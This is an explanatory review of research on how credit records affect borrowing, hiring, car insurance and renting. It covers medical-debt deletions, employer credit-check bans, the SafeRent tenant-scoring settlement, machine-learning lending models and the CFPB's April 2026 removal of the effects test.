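In 2017, American credit bureaus removed public records such as court judgments and tax liens from credit reports, but kept bankruptcies. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* followed people who had a record removed and people who never had one. A year later, people who had a record removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt each rose by 6 percent.

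As in Chile, the deletion hurt some people who had never had a public record, because credit to people without records shifted from parts of the market where records had been common to parts where they had been rare. A lender who can no longer see the judgments has more reason to worry about borrowers who resemble those with judgments. But total credit did not change significantly, and the net effect was positive for people with low scores and for people in areas with a high share of Black residents. Pooling therefore does not always hurt the groups that a deletion is meant to help. The American purge may have done less damage than the Chilean one because lenders could still see late payments and unpaid loans, though nobody has tested this directly.

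### Medical debts

American campaigners want to delete unpaid medical bills more than any other bad mark, because people rarely choose to fall ill and the bills are often wrong. In spring 2023 the three national credit bureaus stopped reporting medical debts under $500. According to *Consumer Credit and the Removal of Medical Collections from Credit Reports*, an analysis by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, this removed at least one debt from the reports of 22.8 million people.

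Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports*, compared people whose largest medical debt in 2022 was just under $500 with people whose largest was just over. Whether a hospital bill falls just above or just below that line is largely chance. In a sample of 272,490 people, the deletion reduced the number of medical debts on a report by 61 percent. The researchers found no gain in borrowing, credit limits or repayment over the next two years, and no drop in payday loan use. The data rule out an increase in total balances of more than 5 percent after one year. But many larger debts had also disappeared by 2024, so the two groups differed by only 0.3 debts per person.

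The deletion probably had no effect because lenders had little use for the information. Duarte and colleagues built a machine-learning model that predicts default from 48 items on a credit report, and it worked almost as well without the medical debts, including those above $500. The medical items were about as useful as random numbers. Medical debts could still distort the predictions for people with low incomes and short credit histories, whose files contain little else.

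Earlier evidence looked more promising. In a study of medical debts removed from credit reports between 2012 and 2020, the CFPB found that people's scores rose by an average of 25 points in the first quarter after a removal. The common scoring formulas then counted medical debts, often just like any other unpaid bill, so deleting one could raise a score automatically. VantageScore stopped counting medical debts in January 2023, just before the deletion that Duarte and colleagues studied, but FICO's most widely used score still counts those of $500 or more.

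*The Effects of Medical Debt Relief* (Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments in which some people had their medical debts forgiven. Access to credit improved modestly if the debt would otherwise have appeared on a credit report and not at all if it wouldn't, so lenders were responding to the mark rather than the debt itself. Together with the later null result, this suggests that a mark restricts credit only while a scoring formula or a lender gives it weight.

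### Who may delete medical debts

In January 2025, the CFPB issued a rule to remove the remaining medical debts from the reports that lenders use. The credit bureaus' trade group, the CDIA, sued, and a federal court in Texas cancelled the rule that July, after the CFPB's new leadership had sided with the industry. In a statement on the ruling, CDIA (2025) argued that the ban would have left lenders with "an inaccurate and incomplete picture". Thirty US senators argued that leaving the debts on reports keeps working families from getting credit. The work by Duarte and colleagues gives little support to either side, because the debts hardly predict default, so removing them would make little difference to lenders or borrowers.

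States have continued to act on their own. By September 2026, fifteen states and the District of Columbia had laws restricting medical debt on credit reports, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an advocacy group that represented defenders of the CFPB rule. These laws may not survive, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act overrides some state rules and courts disagree about which ones. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld a Maine law that restricted the reporting of medical debt. Maine has since replaced that law's 180-day waiting period with a complete ban, and a court there is again considering whether federal law overrides the state's rules. Debt collectors have also challenged Colorado's law.

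On 10 August 2026, a federal court in Texas blocked a state law that kept certain bills from out-of-network doctors and hospitals off credit reports. Orrick's *District court holds FCRA expressly preempts Texas law barring out-of-network medical debts* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the court relied on Congress's decision in 2003 to repeal a provision that would have let states pass stronger protections from a later date. The court rejected the industry's broadest argument, that federal law overrides every state law about the contents of credit reports. But it held that states may not add protections concerning negative information, as the laws in the fifteen states do. The ruling stops only Texas from enforcing its law, so for now a patient's unpaid hospital bill may appear on a credit report in one state and not in another.

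## Credit records used by employers, insurers and landlords

A hospital bill that stays on a credit report can be seen by companies that have no intention of lending the patient money. Employers and insurers were buying credit bureaus' files over a hundred years ago, and a 1970 federal law allows both uses. Kiviat points out that landlords now use credit scores to judge who will pay the rent, utility companies use them to judge who will pay on time, and hospitals use them to decide whose debts to pursue. If Fourcade and Healy are right that disadvantage in one market spreads to others, someone who falls behind on a loan should also find it harder to get a job, insure a car or rent a home.

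### What an employer sees

An American employer who runs a credit check gets a report without a credit score. According to OnLabor, a blog about labour law, the report lists the applicant's credit accounts, payment history, bankruptcies and liens, and any past employers the applicant named when applying for credit. About half of American employers check these reports for at least some jobs.

A lender can put credit report information through a formula, but employers have no formula linking debts to behaviour at work. Kiviat (2019) interviewed 57 hiring professionals for *The art of deciding with data* and found that their methods varied widely. She reports in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, *How Do Employers Use Credit Reports in Hiring Decisions*, that some counted the accounts with debt collectors while others added up the overdue amounts. Some worried about unpaid child support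 or old addresses that didn't match the applicant's CV.

A few employers had firm rules, such as rejecting anyone with more than three accounts in collection. Most did not, and many of those who did made exceptions. Kiviat explains in *An inside view of credit checks in hiring* (2017) that the decision often depended on whether the applicant could give a good explanation. Most recruiters would forgive debts that came from a divorce, an illness or a lost job, but the applicant had to know to mention the cause and had to sound sorry enough.

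Recruiters also seemed to forgive people whose lives resembled their own. One woman thought an unpaid Best Buy card showed frivolous spending, while a man thought it might be understandable, since nobody likes paying for electronics that break. A headhunter put forward two candidates whose credit problems came from a divorce and a mistaken foreclosure, but a wealthy superior rejected both.

Kiviat didn't observe any applicants, so her interviews can't show how many people lose jobs this way. *Disparate Impact?* (O'Brien and Kiviat, 2018) describes a survey experiment with 1,050 hiring professionals, in which a bad credit report made them significantly less likely to recommend an applicant. The result makes it hard to argue that recruiters ignore the reports, although recommending someone in a survey is not the same as hiring them.

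Some employers run credit checks mainly so that, if an employee later steals, they can show regulators or business partners that they looked into the person's past. This can make them rigid about paperwork. One company ignored medical debts only if the credit report labelled them as medical, so it turned down an applicant who had put his medical bills on credit cards and fallen behind. Recruiters may also insist that an applicant get a mistake in the report corrected before they will ignore it. That can take months, and few employers hold a job open that long.

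This only partly fits the theory of classification situations. Fourcade and Healy describe one number that affects a person in several markets, but employers never see that number. In hiring, the credit report carries over instead of the score, and its effect depends on who reads it. Two people with a score of 650 may have quite different reports, and a recruiter may excuse one and reject the other.

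### What happened when states banned credit checks

Washington restricted credit checks in hiring in 2007, and by November 2018 ten other states had done so. Supporters of these laws feared a poverty trap, in which people with bad credit can't get the jobs they need to repair it. Every ban exempts some jobs, typically in management, finance or security.

Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, studied the people whom the bans should help most. They used a government survey that followed 42,030 households from May 2008 to December 2013 and recorded who was working each week. The survey did not ask about credit scores, so they looked for people whose households had failed to meet all essential expenses at some point in the past year. This is a reasonable substitute because, in another survey, 57 percent of people who found it very difficult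 to pay their bills reported a score of 620 or less, compared with 19 percent of other people.

The researchers compared job searches before and after each ban, using states without bans to account for national trends. Among financially distressed jobseekers, a ban raised the rate of finding work by about 28 percent. Before the bans, 21.5 percent of them found a job within three months, compared with 27.2 percent of other jobseekers, and the bans roughly closed that gap. Friedberg and colleagues estimate that the average distressed jobseeker, who would otherwise have searched for 26 weeks, found work seven weeks sooner and earned an extra $3,700. (Dividing 26 by 1.28 gives about 20, so six weeks is probably nearer the mark.)

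Two findings give good reason to think the bans caused this. People whose last job was in a field exempt from the bans did not benefit. And when Friedberg and colleagues assigned the bans to states at random 1,000 times, the real bans produced a stronger result than 96.7 percent of the random ones.

Distressed people hired under a ban also kept their jobs longer than those hired without one. If credit reports had been protecting employers from bad workers, one would expect the opposite. Still, a survey like this can't detect rare but expensive events such as embezzlement, which employers say they worry about.

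### Employers ask for something else

An employer who can't see a credit report may look for other evidence. Clifford and Shoag (2016), in *No More Credit Score*, examined 74 million online job advertisements from 2007 to 2014. After a ban on employer credit checks, a larger share of the jobs in areas with low credit scores required a college degree or previous experience. Such a ban therefore helps applicants who have a degree and unpaid bills, but hurts those who pay on time and didn't go to college.

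Clifford and Shoag had no credit scores for individual workers, so they compared neighbourhoods. After the bans, employment rose by about 1.9 to 3.3 percent among residents of neighbourhoods with an average credit score below 620. In neighbourhoods with an average between 630 and 650, it fell relative to other places. Employment in finance, which the bans typically exempt, did not change. The pattern suggests that some of the new jobs in the lowest-scoring neighbourhoods came at the expense of people in neighbourhoods with slightly higher scores.

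They also found that Black people of prime working age became 1 percentage point more likely to be unemployed after a ban, compared with the change among White people. People under 22 also did worse, as one would expect if employers were asking for more experience.

The bans may also have discouraged hiring. *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (Cortés, Glover and Tasci, 2019) found that advertisements for jobs covered by a ban fell by 5.5 percent relative to exempt jobs in the same county. The fall was larger in counties with many subprime borrowers and in occupations that employ people without degrees, where employers have less other information about applicants. Because the figure is relative, part of it could come from employers advertising more exempt jobs rather than fewer covered ones.

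### How a ban can hurt the group with worse credit

Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that bans on employer credit checks lowered the job-finding rate of Black jobseekers by 3 percentage points. The share of Black new hires who then lost their jobs involuntarily rose by 4 points. These results are surprising because Black Americans have lower credit scores on average and might be expected to gain from the bans.

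Bartik and Nelson's explanation is that employers judge Black applicants less accurately than White applicants when they use interviews and screening tools other than credit reports. They estimate that the errors are typically about 60 percent larger for Black applicants. If so, credit reports help employers more in judging Black applicants than White applicants, even if Black applicants have worse reports on average.

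An invented example shows how this works. Groups G and H each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 would be good workers and 50 would be poor ones. An employer hires anyone who has at least a 70 percent chance of being good. Group H has worse credit, with 40 clean reports compared with 60 in group G. But in both groups, the share of good workers with a clean report is 40 percentage points higher than the share of poor workers with one. The groups also differ in how reliable their interviews are:

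| | Group G | Group H |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who pass the interview | 40 | 30 |
| Poor workers who pass the interview | 10 | 20 |
| Good workers who pass and have a clean report | 32 | 18 |
| Poor workers who pass and have a clean report | 4 | 4 |
| Hired with credit checks | 36 | 22 |
| Hired after a ban | 50 | 0 |

With credit checks, the employer hires people who pass the interview and have a clean report. In group H, 22 people meet both conditions, and 18 of them (82 percent) are good workers. After a ban, the employer has only the interview to go on. In group G, 80 percent of those who pass it are good workers, so the employer hires all 50. In group H, only 60 percent are, so the employer hires nobody. The ban therefore eliminates all the jobs held by group H, the group with worse credit reports.

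The example greatly exaggerates the size of the effect. It also assumes that the employer trusts an interview less because of the applicant's group, which American law forbids if the groups are racial. An employer who treated everyone alike would hire all 100 people who passed the interview, 70 of whom would be good workers. Group H would then gain from the ban, so the harm in this example comes from the ban and the employer's discrimination together.

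Clifford and Shoag describe a related possibility, in which employers expect less of one group on average. A good credit report would then let a member of that group overcome the low expectation, and a ban on employer credit checks would remove that opportunity.

Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores are less precise for minority borrowers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bartik and Nelson's explanation, because an imprecise credit report can still help an employer if the interview is even less precise. A more serious objection is that credit reports may not contain any information about how people work. Dobbie and colleagues found that a hidden bankruptcy hardly predicted whether someone would stay in a job, and Friedberg and colleagues cite several other studies that found little connection between credit and performance. If the reports are nearly useless to employers, losing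 them should not make hiring much less accurate, and Bartik and Nelson's results would need another explanation.

### Whether the findings can all be true

The findings are mostly compatible because they concern different people. Friedberg and colleagues calculate that a 28 percent rise in job-finding would eventually increase the employment rate of distressed people by about 2 percentage points. These people make up only 18 percent of the labour force, so total employment would rise by about 0.36 points if employment among everyone else stayed the same. A fall of 0.44 points among the other 82 percent would cancel that gain. A loss that small is easy to miss in a survey, and Friedberg and colleagues say their results can't rule it out. The studies agree that the bans had little or no effect on total employment.

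A ban on employer credit checks may help a Black jobseeker with unpaid bills and hurt one with a clean report but little experience. Black jobseekers would lose on average only if the losses outweighed the gains, which is a fairly demanding condition given how common low scores are. Friedberg and colleagues could not test whether this happens because their survey included few Black jobseekers in the states with bans.

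In Corbae and Glover's model of the labour market, banning employer credit checks ends the poverty trap but makes matching between employers and workers less efficient. Job-finding rises by 1.7 percent for less productive workers and falls by 1.3 percent for more productive ones. These changes are far smaller than the 28 percent rise Friedberg and colleagues found, partly because the model sorts people by productivity, and many less productive workers have good credit. An earlier version implied a 27 percent rise for the fifth of people with the worst credit.

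However, Dobbie and colleagues found no change in how many people with a past bankruptcy worked during the year in the first four states to ban employer credit checks. Friedberg and colleagues repeated the analysis and got the same result, but they suggest that annual data are too coarse to show someone finding a job a few weeks sooner. That is plausible, but it also means that the harm from a credit check is usually a delay of weeks rather than a lasting exclusion from work.

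All these studies rely on about ten state laws, most of which took effect during or soon after a deep recession. If something else was changing in those states at the same time, it could have skewed the results of every study.

### Credit scores in car insurance

Car insurers use credit data much more mechanically than employers do. In the early 1990s, Fair Isaac and several other companies worked out how to predict insurance claims from credit records, and insurers began to set prices with the resulting scores. Some drivers' premiums at least doubled, although they had not had an accident. The people who complained to regulators probably had the largest increases, so these cases don't show what a low score typically costs.

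*The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (Kiviat, 2019) examines how insurers defended the scores, using more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from hearings and other debates. The insurers relied on actuarial fairness, the principle that each customer should pay what the insurer expects them to cost. On this view, a score that predicts claims is fair to use even if nobody knows why it predicts them. An Allstate lawyer told Congress that his company used the scores because they predicted risk, whatever the explanation.

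By the end of the 1990s, most regulators accepted that credit scores predicted insurance claims, but they still wanted to know why. Fair Isaac said that people who are careful with money are also careful with their cars. The insurance commissioner of Arkansas suggested instead that people with little money claim more because they can't pay for repairs themselves.

Suppose two drivers each have an accident that causes $700 of damage. One can afford a policy with a $1,000 deductible, the amount she must pay before insurance covers anything, so she pays for the repair and makes no claim. The other has a $250 deductible and no savings, so he claims $450. A score that predicts claims will rate him as a higher risk even though they drove equally badly, and he may pay more partly because he is poor. A witness at a 2010 congressional hearing admitted that he had seen no study showing that credit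 scores predict accidents.

If the scores measure carelessness, insurers are charging people for something they do, but if they measure a lack of savings, insurers are charging people more for already being worse off. Insurers answered the charge of racial bias by saying that the scores predicted claims within every racial group. Scores that predicted equally well for everyone could still raise the average price for Black drivers, because Black drivers were more likely to have low scores. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission reported that more than a quarter of African Americans had scores in the bottom tenth, while only 3 percent had scores in the top tenth.

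Most states responded by making exceptions. Twenty-nine adopted all or part of a model law that requires insurers to make allowances for people whose credit was damaged by events such as a serious illness, a divorce, identity theft or at least three months of unemployment. The law also treats several mortgage enquiries within 30 days as one, so that people can compare lenders without hurting their scores. Kiviat calls this "de-commensuration", meaning that lawmakers separated people they saw as blameless from others whom the score had grouped with them. These exceptions help people who can point to a particular misfortune, but do much less for those who have simply been poor for a long time.

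By 2016, only four states had banned insurers outright from using credit scores to set premiums. One reason is that a ban raises some people's premiums. If half of an insurer's customers cost it $1,200 a year each and the other half cost it $800 each, it can charge everyone $1,000, or use scores to charge the first group $1,200 and the second $800. Banning the scores would save each customer in the first group $200 a year and cost each customer in the second group $200. In 2006, polls suggested that Oregon voters would approve a ban. The insurance industry then spent $5 million on a campaign that turned public opinion by arguing that people with good credit should not have to subsidise people with bad credit.

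The public does not consider all predictive data fair to use. For *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (2021), Kiviat asked a representative sample of Americans which information car insurers and lenders may fairly use, from credit scores to web browsing. Respondents distinguished sharply between types of data even when she told them the data predicted claims or defaults.

Of the three markets, insurance best fits the claim about spread. Insurers factor a person's credit history directly into the price, whereas a recruiter can listen to an applicant's explanation of a bad record. Drivers with low scores can usually still get insurance, so this is mostly within-market classification.

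### How landlords choose tenants

Landlords mainly decide whether to accept an applicant. They may ask a risky applicant for a larger deposit, but refusing is simpler. Many buy reports from tenant-screening companies, which check credit, eviction and criminal records. These reports routinely contain wrong or outdated information, according to *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* (Karpinski, 2025).

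*Racial Discrimination in Housing* (Rosen, Garboden and Cossyleon, 2021) is based on interviews with and observation of 157 landlords in Baltimore, Cleveland, Dallas and Washington. American cities are so segregated that landlords usually choose among applicants of the same race, whereas studies of housing discrimination often test whether landlords prefer White applicants to Black ones. Some of the landlords used screening algorithms, and others visited applicants at home to see how they lived.

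Rosen and colleagues conclude that race still affects landlords' choice of tenants. Landlords judge Black or Latino applicants against stereotypes that combine race with class and gender, which limits where poor tenants with housing subsidies can live. A landlord whose applicants are all Black can't favour White ones, but can still reject those who seem to fit a stereotype. The fieldwork explains how landlords think, but it can't show whether algorithms or home visits exclude more people.

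Tenant-scoring algorithms need to be compared with the alternative, which is often a landlord's opinion of the applicant's living room. A score excludes that opinion, but it may also leave out something important, and the applicant may have no one to tell.

### The SafeRent case

In spring 2021, a Black woman named Mary Louis applied for a flat in Massachusetts. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of the rent directly to the landlord. The management company, which used a score from the screening company SafeRent Solutions, turned her down. Bedayn (2024) reports in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* that Louis appealed with references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not overrule the screening result.

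Louis and another Black voucher holder sued in May 2022, together with a local non-profit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, the score ran from 200 to 800 and relied heavily on credit history and eviction records, but did not account for vouchers. The plaintiffs argued that this discriminated against Black and Hispanic voucher holders, who tend to have lower credit scores.

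Leaving housing vouchers out of a tenant's score is a serious flaw even if only the landlord's money matters. Housing authorities pay over 73 percent of the rent on average, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, an account by Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. On a rent of $1,500, the tenant would pay about $405. If a voucher holder has a 20 percent chance of missing her share in a given month, and a tenant without a voucher has a 6 percent chance of missing the full rent, the landlord can expect to lose $81 a month on the first and $90 on the second. A score based only on the chance of a missed payment would rank the voucher holder as a much worse risk, although she would cost the landlord slightly less.

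SafeRent argued that the housing law did not apply to it because landlords made the final decision. In July 2023 the judge rejected this argument and let the discrimination claims go ahead, without deciding whether the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The ruling was important for companies that sell scores because the plaintiffs had alleged that landlords relied on the score alone.

The parties then settled, and the court gave its final approval in November 2024. SafeRent admitted no fault and agreed to pay up to $2.275 million. Of this, up to $1.175 million was for voucher holders whom Massachusetts landlords had turned down because of their scores, and $1.1 million was for the plaintiffs' legal fees and costs. For at least five years, SafeRent may not give landlords scores for applicants with vouchers, or recommend whether to accept them, unless outside experts approved by the plaintiffs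 have checked the scoring model for fairness.

After the refusal, Louis eventually moved into a flat that her son found on Facebook Marketplace, which cost $200 more and was in a less desirable area. Under the settlement, SafeRent can still send landlords background information about voucher holders. A landlord who receives it without a score has to decide what it means, as recruiters do with credit reports. An applicant like Louis might then get a chance to explain herself, but she would also depend on the kind of personal judgement that Rosen and colleagues found to be influenced by race and class.

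## Machine-learning and automated lending

Lenders have mostly moved from human judgment to scores, and some now advertise machine-learning models, in which software finds patterns that no modeller specified. The effect of a new model depends on what it replaces. A loan officer may be prejudiced or may not bother with small loans, but an older score already applies one formula to everybody, so replacing it can only change who looks risky and by how much.

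### How a more accurate model can widen a gap

On the invented scorecard, everyone with low card balances gets 20 points. A more flexible model might give balances a lot of weight for people who have missed a payment and very little for people who haven't, so it can distinguish between people who get the same score on the scorecard.

Suppose an older score gives 200 people the same 10 percent risk of default. A newer model finds that half of them have a 5 percent risk and half a 15 percent risk, and it is right. The lender has the same costs as in the earlier pricing examples. It used to charge all 200 people its break-even rate of 12.2 percent. Now it charges the safer half 8.4 percent and the riskier half 16.5 percent. The 200 people belong to two groups:

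| | Group J | Group K |
|---|---|---|
| Safer people | 70 | 30 |
| Riskier people | 30 | 70 |
| Average rate with the older score | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Average rate with the newer model | 10.8% | 14.1% |

Prices now vary more within each group, and a gap of about 3 points has opened between the groups. The newer model doesn't use group membership, and the average predicted risk of all 200 people is still 10 percent. The older score was too imprecise to reflect that 12 percent of group K and 8 percent of group J would default.

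Group K may still gain access to credit, even though it falls behind group J. A lender that refuses anyone with a risk above 8 percent would have rejected all 200 people under the older score. With the newer model, it accepts 70 people from group J and 30 from group K.

The gap could just as easily have moved the other way. If group K had contained 70 of the safer people, the newer model would have lowered the group's average rate. Greater accuracy spreads predictions out, but which group benefits depends on which group's risk the older score had overestimated.

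### Mortgages under a newer model

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, used data on American mortgages to compare two predictions of each borrower's chance of default, one from a traditional statistical model and one from machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning.

The researchers then fed the predictions into a simple model of a lending market. Interest rates diverged between and within racial groups, but according to their summary on the economics site VoxEU, machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages. These simulated results are close to the wider access and more unequal terms that Fourcade and Healy's theory predicts.

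A flexible model could produce these results in two ways. It might find real patterns that the older model was too rigid to capture, such as a risk that rises slowly at first and then steeply. Or it might work out a borrower's race from a combination of other facts, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. To tell these apart, they also gave race to the models directly. Triangulation would have been a plausible source of the newer model's advantage if the older model had then caught up, but most of the change came from flexibility. A ban on proxies for race would therefore not have prevented the gap in rates from growing.

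### A conventional score and its errors

Albanesi and Vamossy reached a more hopeful conclusion by comparing a widely used credit score with their own machine-learning model. Their sample, from the credit bureau Experian, covered a million households from 2004 to 2015. The model used 79 items from each credit file to predict the same outcome as commercial scores, a serious delinquency within two years.

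The credit score ranked a defaulter below a non-defaulter about 85 percent of the time, compared with about 91 percent for the new model. The score also performed noticeably worse during the 2007–2009 crisis, while the model's performance held steady. Albanesi and Vamossy calculate that the score put 41 percent of consumers in the wrong risk category. It misclassified 70 percent of people in the near-prime category, just below prime, but only 26 percent of those in the top category.

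Nobody can observe one person's true chance of default, so the "right" category here is largely the one the researchers' model assigns. Even so, the score gave the same label to people with very different risks. Among people with subprime scores, 22 percent defaulted about as often as near-prime borrowers, whose typical default rate was 22 percent, and 15 percent defaulted about as often as deep-subprime borrowers, whose typical rate was 68 percent.

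Young and low-income people ranked higher under the new model, as did minority borrowers in most cases. The improvement was largest among people who did not go on to default. The model gave less weight to the length of a person's credit history, which explained 8 percent of the variation in its rankings, compared with a reported 15 percent for the credit score. It also gave less weight to recent credit applications and more to the amounts owed.

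Similar changes to the invented scorecard would help Ben. Suppose an old account is worth 10 points instead of 20, and low balances are worth 30 instead of 20. Ben has low balances but a new account, so his score rises from 120 to 130. Ana has an old account but high balances, so her score falls from 160 to 150. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20, although neither has done anything differently.

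Machine learning may not account for all of the improvement. Albanesi and Vamossy retrained their model every quarter, but did not know what period the commercial score's formula was based on. They also point out that scoring companies may restrict their models to keep them acceptable. For example, a company may not want a score that falls when someone pays off a loan, even if that rule would predict default slightly better.

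### Why the two studies disagree

Fuster and colleagues replaced one statistical model of mortgage default with another, using the same information about each loan, including the borrower's credit score, whereas Albanesi and Vamossy replaced the credit score itself. If that score penalises people too heavily for a short history, their model can correct the mistake for everyone with a credit file. A study of people who already have mortgages will miss many of those who would benefit most from that correction.

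The studies also measured race differently. Mortgage lenders have to report applicants' race to the government, so Fuster and colleagues could use individual borrowers' reported race. The Experian data included borrowers' ZIP codes but not their race, so the finding about minority borrowers describes neighbourhoods rather than individuals. It has the same weakness that Bakker and colleagues found in VantageScore's ZIP code study.

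The evidence that a better model would help young people is stronger, because the Experian data include each person's age and length of credit history. Fuster and colleagues have better data on race, at least for mortgages. A young Black applicant might score higher because the new model gives less weight to a short credit history, and then pay more than a White applicant because the model separates risks more finely.

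Albanesi and Vamossy also disagree with Blattner and Nelson, who thought that better modelling could do little about noisy credit files. The new model's advantage was greatest for people with thin files or a past default, which suggests that some of the information that seemed to be missing was already in their files. But a model can't use information that was never reported, such as a phone bill paid on time.

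### Online lenders still use the 660 line

Both studies describe what lenders could do with better models. In *FinTech Lending with LowTech Pricing*, Johnson, Ben-David and colleagues (2023) report that online lenders' actual pricing was much cruder. Their data came from seven large lenders, including LendingClub and Upstart, and covered most online personal loans made in the United States between 2014 and 2020. Their main analysis used 2.3 million three-year loans.

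These companies promised to look beyond the FICO score, yet the score largely determined their interest rates. Borrowers who scored between 660 and 664 paid about 17 percent on average, while those between 655 and 659 paid about 25 percent, a difference of about $41 a month on a three-year loan of $10,000. There was no similar jump above 660. Freddie Mac had chosen 660 in 1995 as a soft threshold for prime mortgages, and two decades later interest rates on unsecured loans from newer companies depended on the same cutoff.

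People with scores of 659 and 660 are practically identical, so comparing them gives unusually good evidence that a score category can affect someone's terms independently of their behaviour. Johnson and colleagues found that, among borrowers with the same risk of default, those below 660 paid about 7 percentage points more, or 45 percent more, than those above the line. The gap did not shrink over the years of the study, though one might expect it to if lenders were competing it away or learning from experience.

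Within the prime and nonprime groups, interest rates varied too little with risk, so safer borrowers subsidised riskier ones in the same group. The lenders had other information that predicted default, including how much of their card limits borrowers were using, but it had little effect on rates.

The source of funding may explain this. American banks, which can fund loans with cheap deposits, mostly stay out of nonprime lending because of regulation, so online lenders face less competition for borrowers with credit scores below 660. Disclosure rules also emphasise the traditional score when these lenders sell their loans as securities. If investors still divide loans at 660, companies with a more accurate model may gain little from using it.

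Johnson and colleagues estimate that more than 83 percent of nonprime borrowers paid more than their risk justified, and that those who were as safe as prime borrowers overpaid by around $1,000 over the life of a loan. These figures assume that every loan should earn the 5 percent return that lenders made on the safest ones. If lenders pay more to fund nonprime loans, part of the estimated overcharge covers that cost, though a borrower with a score of 659 pays it either way. Many nonprime borrowers had few other ways to get an unsecured loan, so being overcharged may still have been better than being refused.

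### When software replaces the loan officer

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program allowed an unusually clean comparison of automated and human lending. The program offered small businesses more than $800 billion in loans, which private lenders issued for a fee. Each loan was a fixed percentage of the firm's payroll, the other terms were the same for everybody, and the government guaranteed the whole amount, so lenders had no reason to worry about default. They only had to decide which applications to process, and many banks received a hundred or more times their usual number.

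Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, examined who received these loans before February 2021, when the rules began to favour small and minority-owned firms. They predicted owners' race from their names and locations, roughly the information a loan officer would see. Black-owned firms received 3.3 percent of the loans from small banks, 6.2 percent of those from the four largest banks and 26.5 percent of those from online lenders, which had automated the most.

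Some of that difference has causes other than prejudice. Black-owned firms tend to be smaller, and processing a small loan by hand is barely profitable. They are also more often in places with few bank branches. Overall, Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than others to get their loan from an online lender, but the difference fell to about 12 points among firms of similar size, industry and location.

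Two further comparisons make the rest hard to explain away. Some small banks hired a software company to process their applications partway through the programme. The share of their loans going to Black-owned firms, initially 4.4 percent, rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that didn't hire one. After adjusting for the kinds of firms and loans involved, the rise was 4.3 points, enough to nearly double the original share.

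The other comparison used about 280,000 applications submitted through Lendio, an online marketplace that sent them to banks or online lenders more or less at random, without input from the applicants. Online lenders approved Black-owned and other firms at the same rate. When applications went to conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than other firms to get the loan and 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan from any lender, so the choice of lender affected whether a business got a loan at all.

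The gap between lenders was wider in areas with more hostility toward Black people, and automation made a bigger difference there. Howell and colleagues gauged this hostility with measures such as racist Google searches and tests of bias. The lenders carried no risk, so it is hard to see a business reason for this pattern, and the researchers conclude that part of the gap was discrimination. They also found that differences in fraud could not fully explain their results. One of the researchers worked for Ocrolus, which sells document-processing services to lenders, but the Lendio comparison does not depend on Ocrolus's data.

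This is good evidence that software can remove an obstacle created by people, but it offers little evidence about scoring, because nobody had to predict default. For an ordinary business loan, an online lender would look at the owner's credit record, and the lower average scores of Black Americans would count against many of the same applicants.

Mortgages provide a test closer to normal lending. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues studied loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed. These companies charge lenders for default risk using a table based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The lender pays the same charge for two borrowers in the same cell of the table, so default risk can't justify charging one more than the other.

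Lenders nevertheless charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more. A 2019 version of the paper found a difference of about 0.08 percentage points on home purchase loans, or roughly $200 a year on a $250,000 mortgage. It also found that the gap in rates was about 40 percent smaller at online lenders than at other lenders, and that online lenders did not discriminate when deciding whom to reject. The published version, however, found smaller gaps at online lenders only for mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration. For mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gaps were similar at online and other lenders.

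Automated lending can charge one group more even without prejudice against its members. If some customers rarely compare offers, a lender can make more money by quoting them a higher rate, and a pricing program can identify those customers as well as a salesman can. Automation seems to help most where people were ignoring or turning away good applicants, and less where the lender profits from unequal prices.

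### American law drops the effects test

Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate, provided it falls disproportionately on a protected group and lacks a legitimate justification. The US Supreme Court accepted this doctrine for employment in 1971. From 1977 it also applied to lending through Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B called it the "effects test", and its official commentary warned lenders that people could use the test to challenge neutral items in a credit-scoring system.

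The test was particularly relevant to new models. A lender could defend a practice that met a real business need, unless a method with less unequal results would meet that need about as well. Suppose most people in Ben's position belonged to a protected group, and the reweighted scorecard predicted default as accurately as the original. A lender that insisted on the original might have lost in court. A model like the one in the mortgage study would have been easier to defend because it predicted default better, even though it widened the gap in rates.

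In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from Regulation B. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the Act bans discrimination against applicants but, unlike the employment and housing laws, contains no wording about effects. The 1977 regulation relied on congressional committee reports, one of which said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", but the Bureau no longer considers such reports enough. It received around 64,500 comments and adopted the rule as proposed. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, traces it to a 2025 executive order telling agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability wherever they could.

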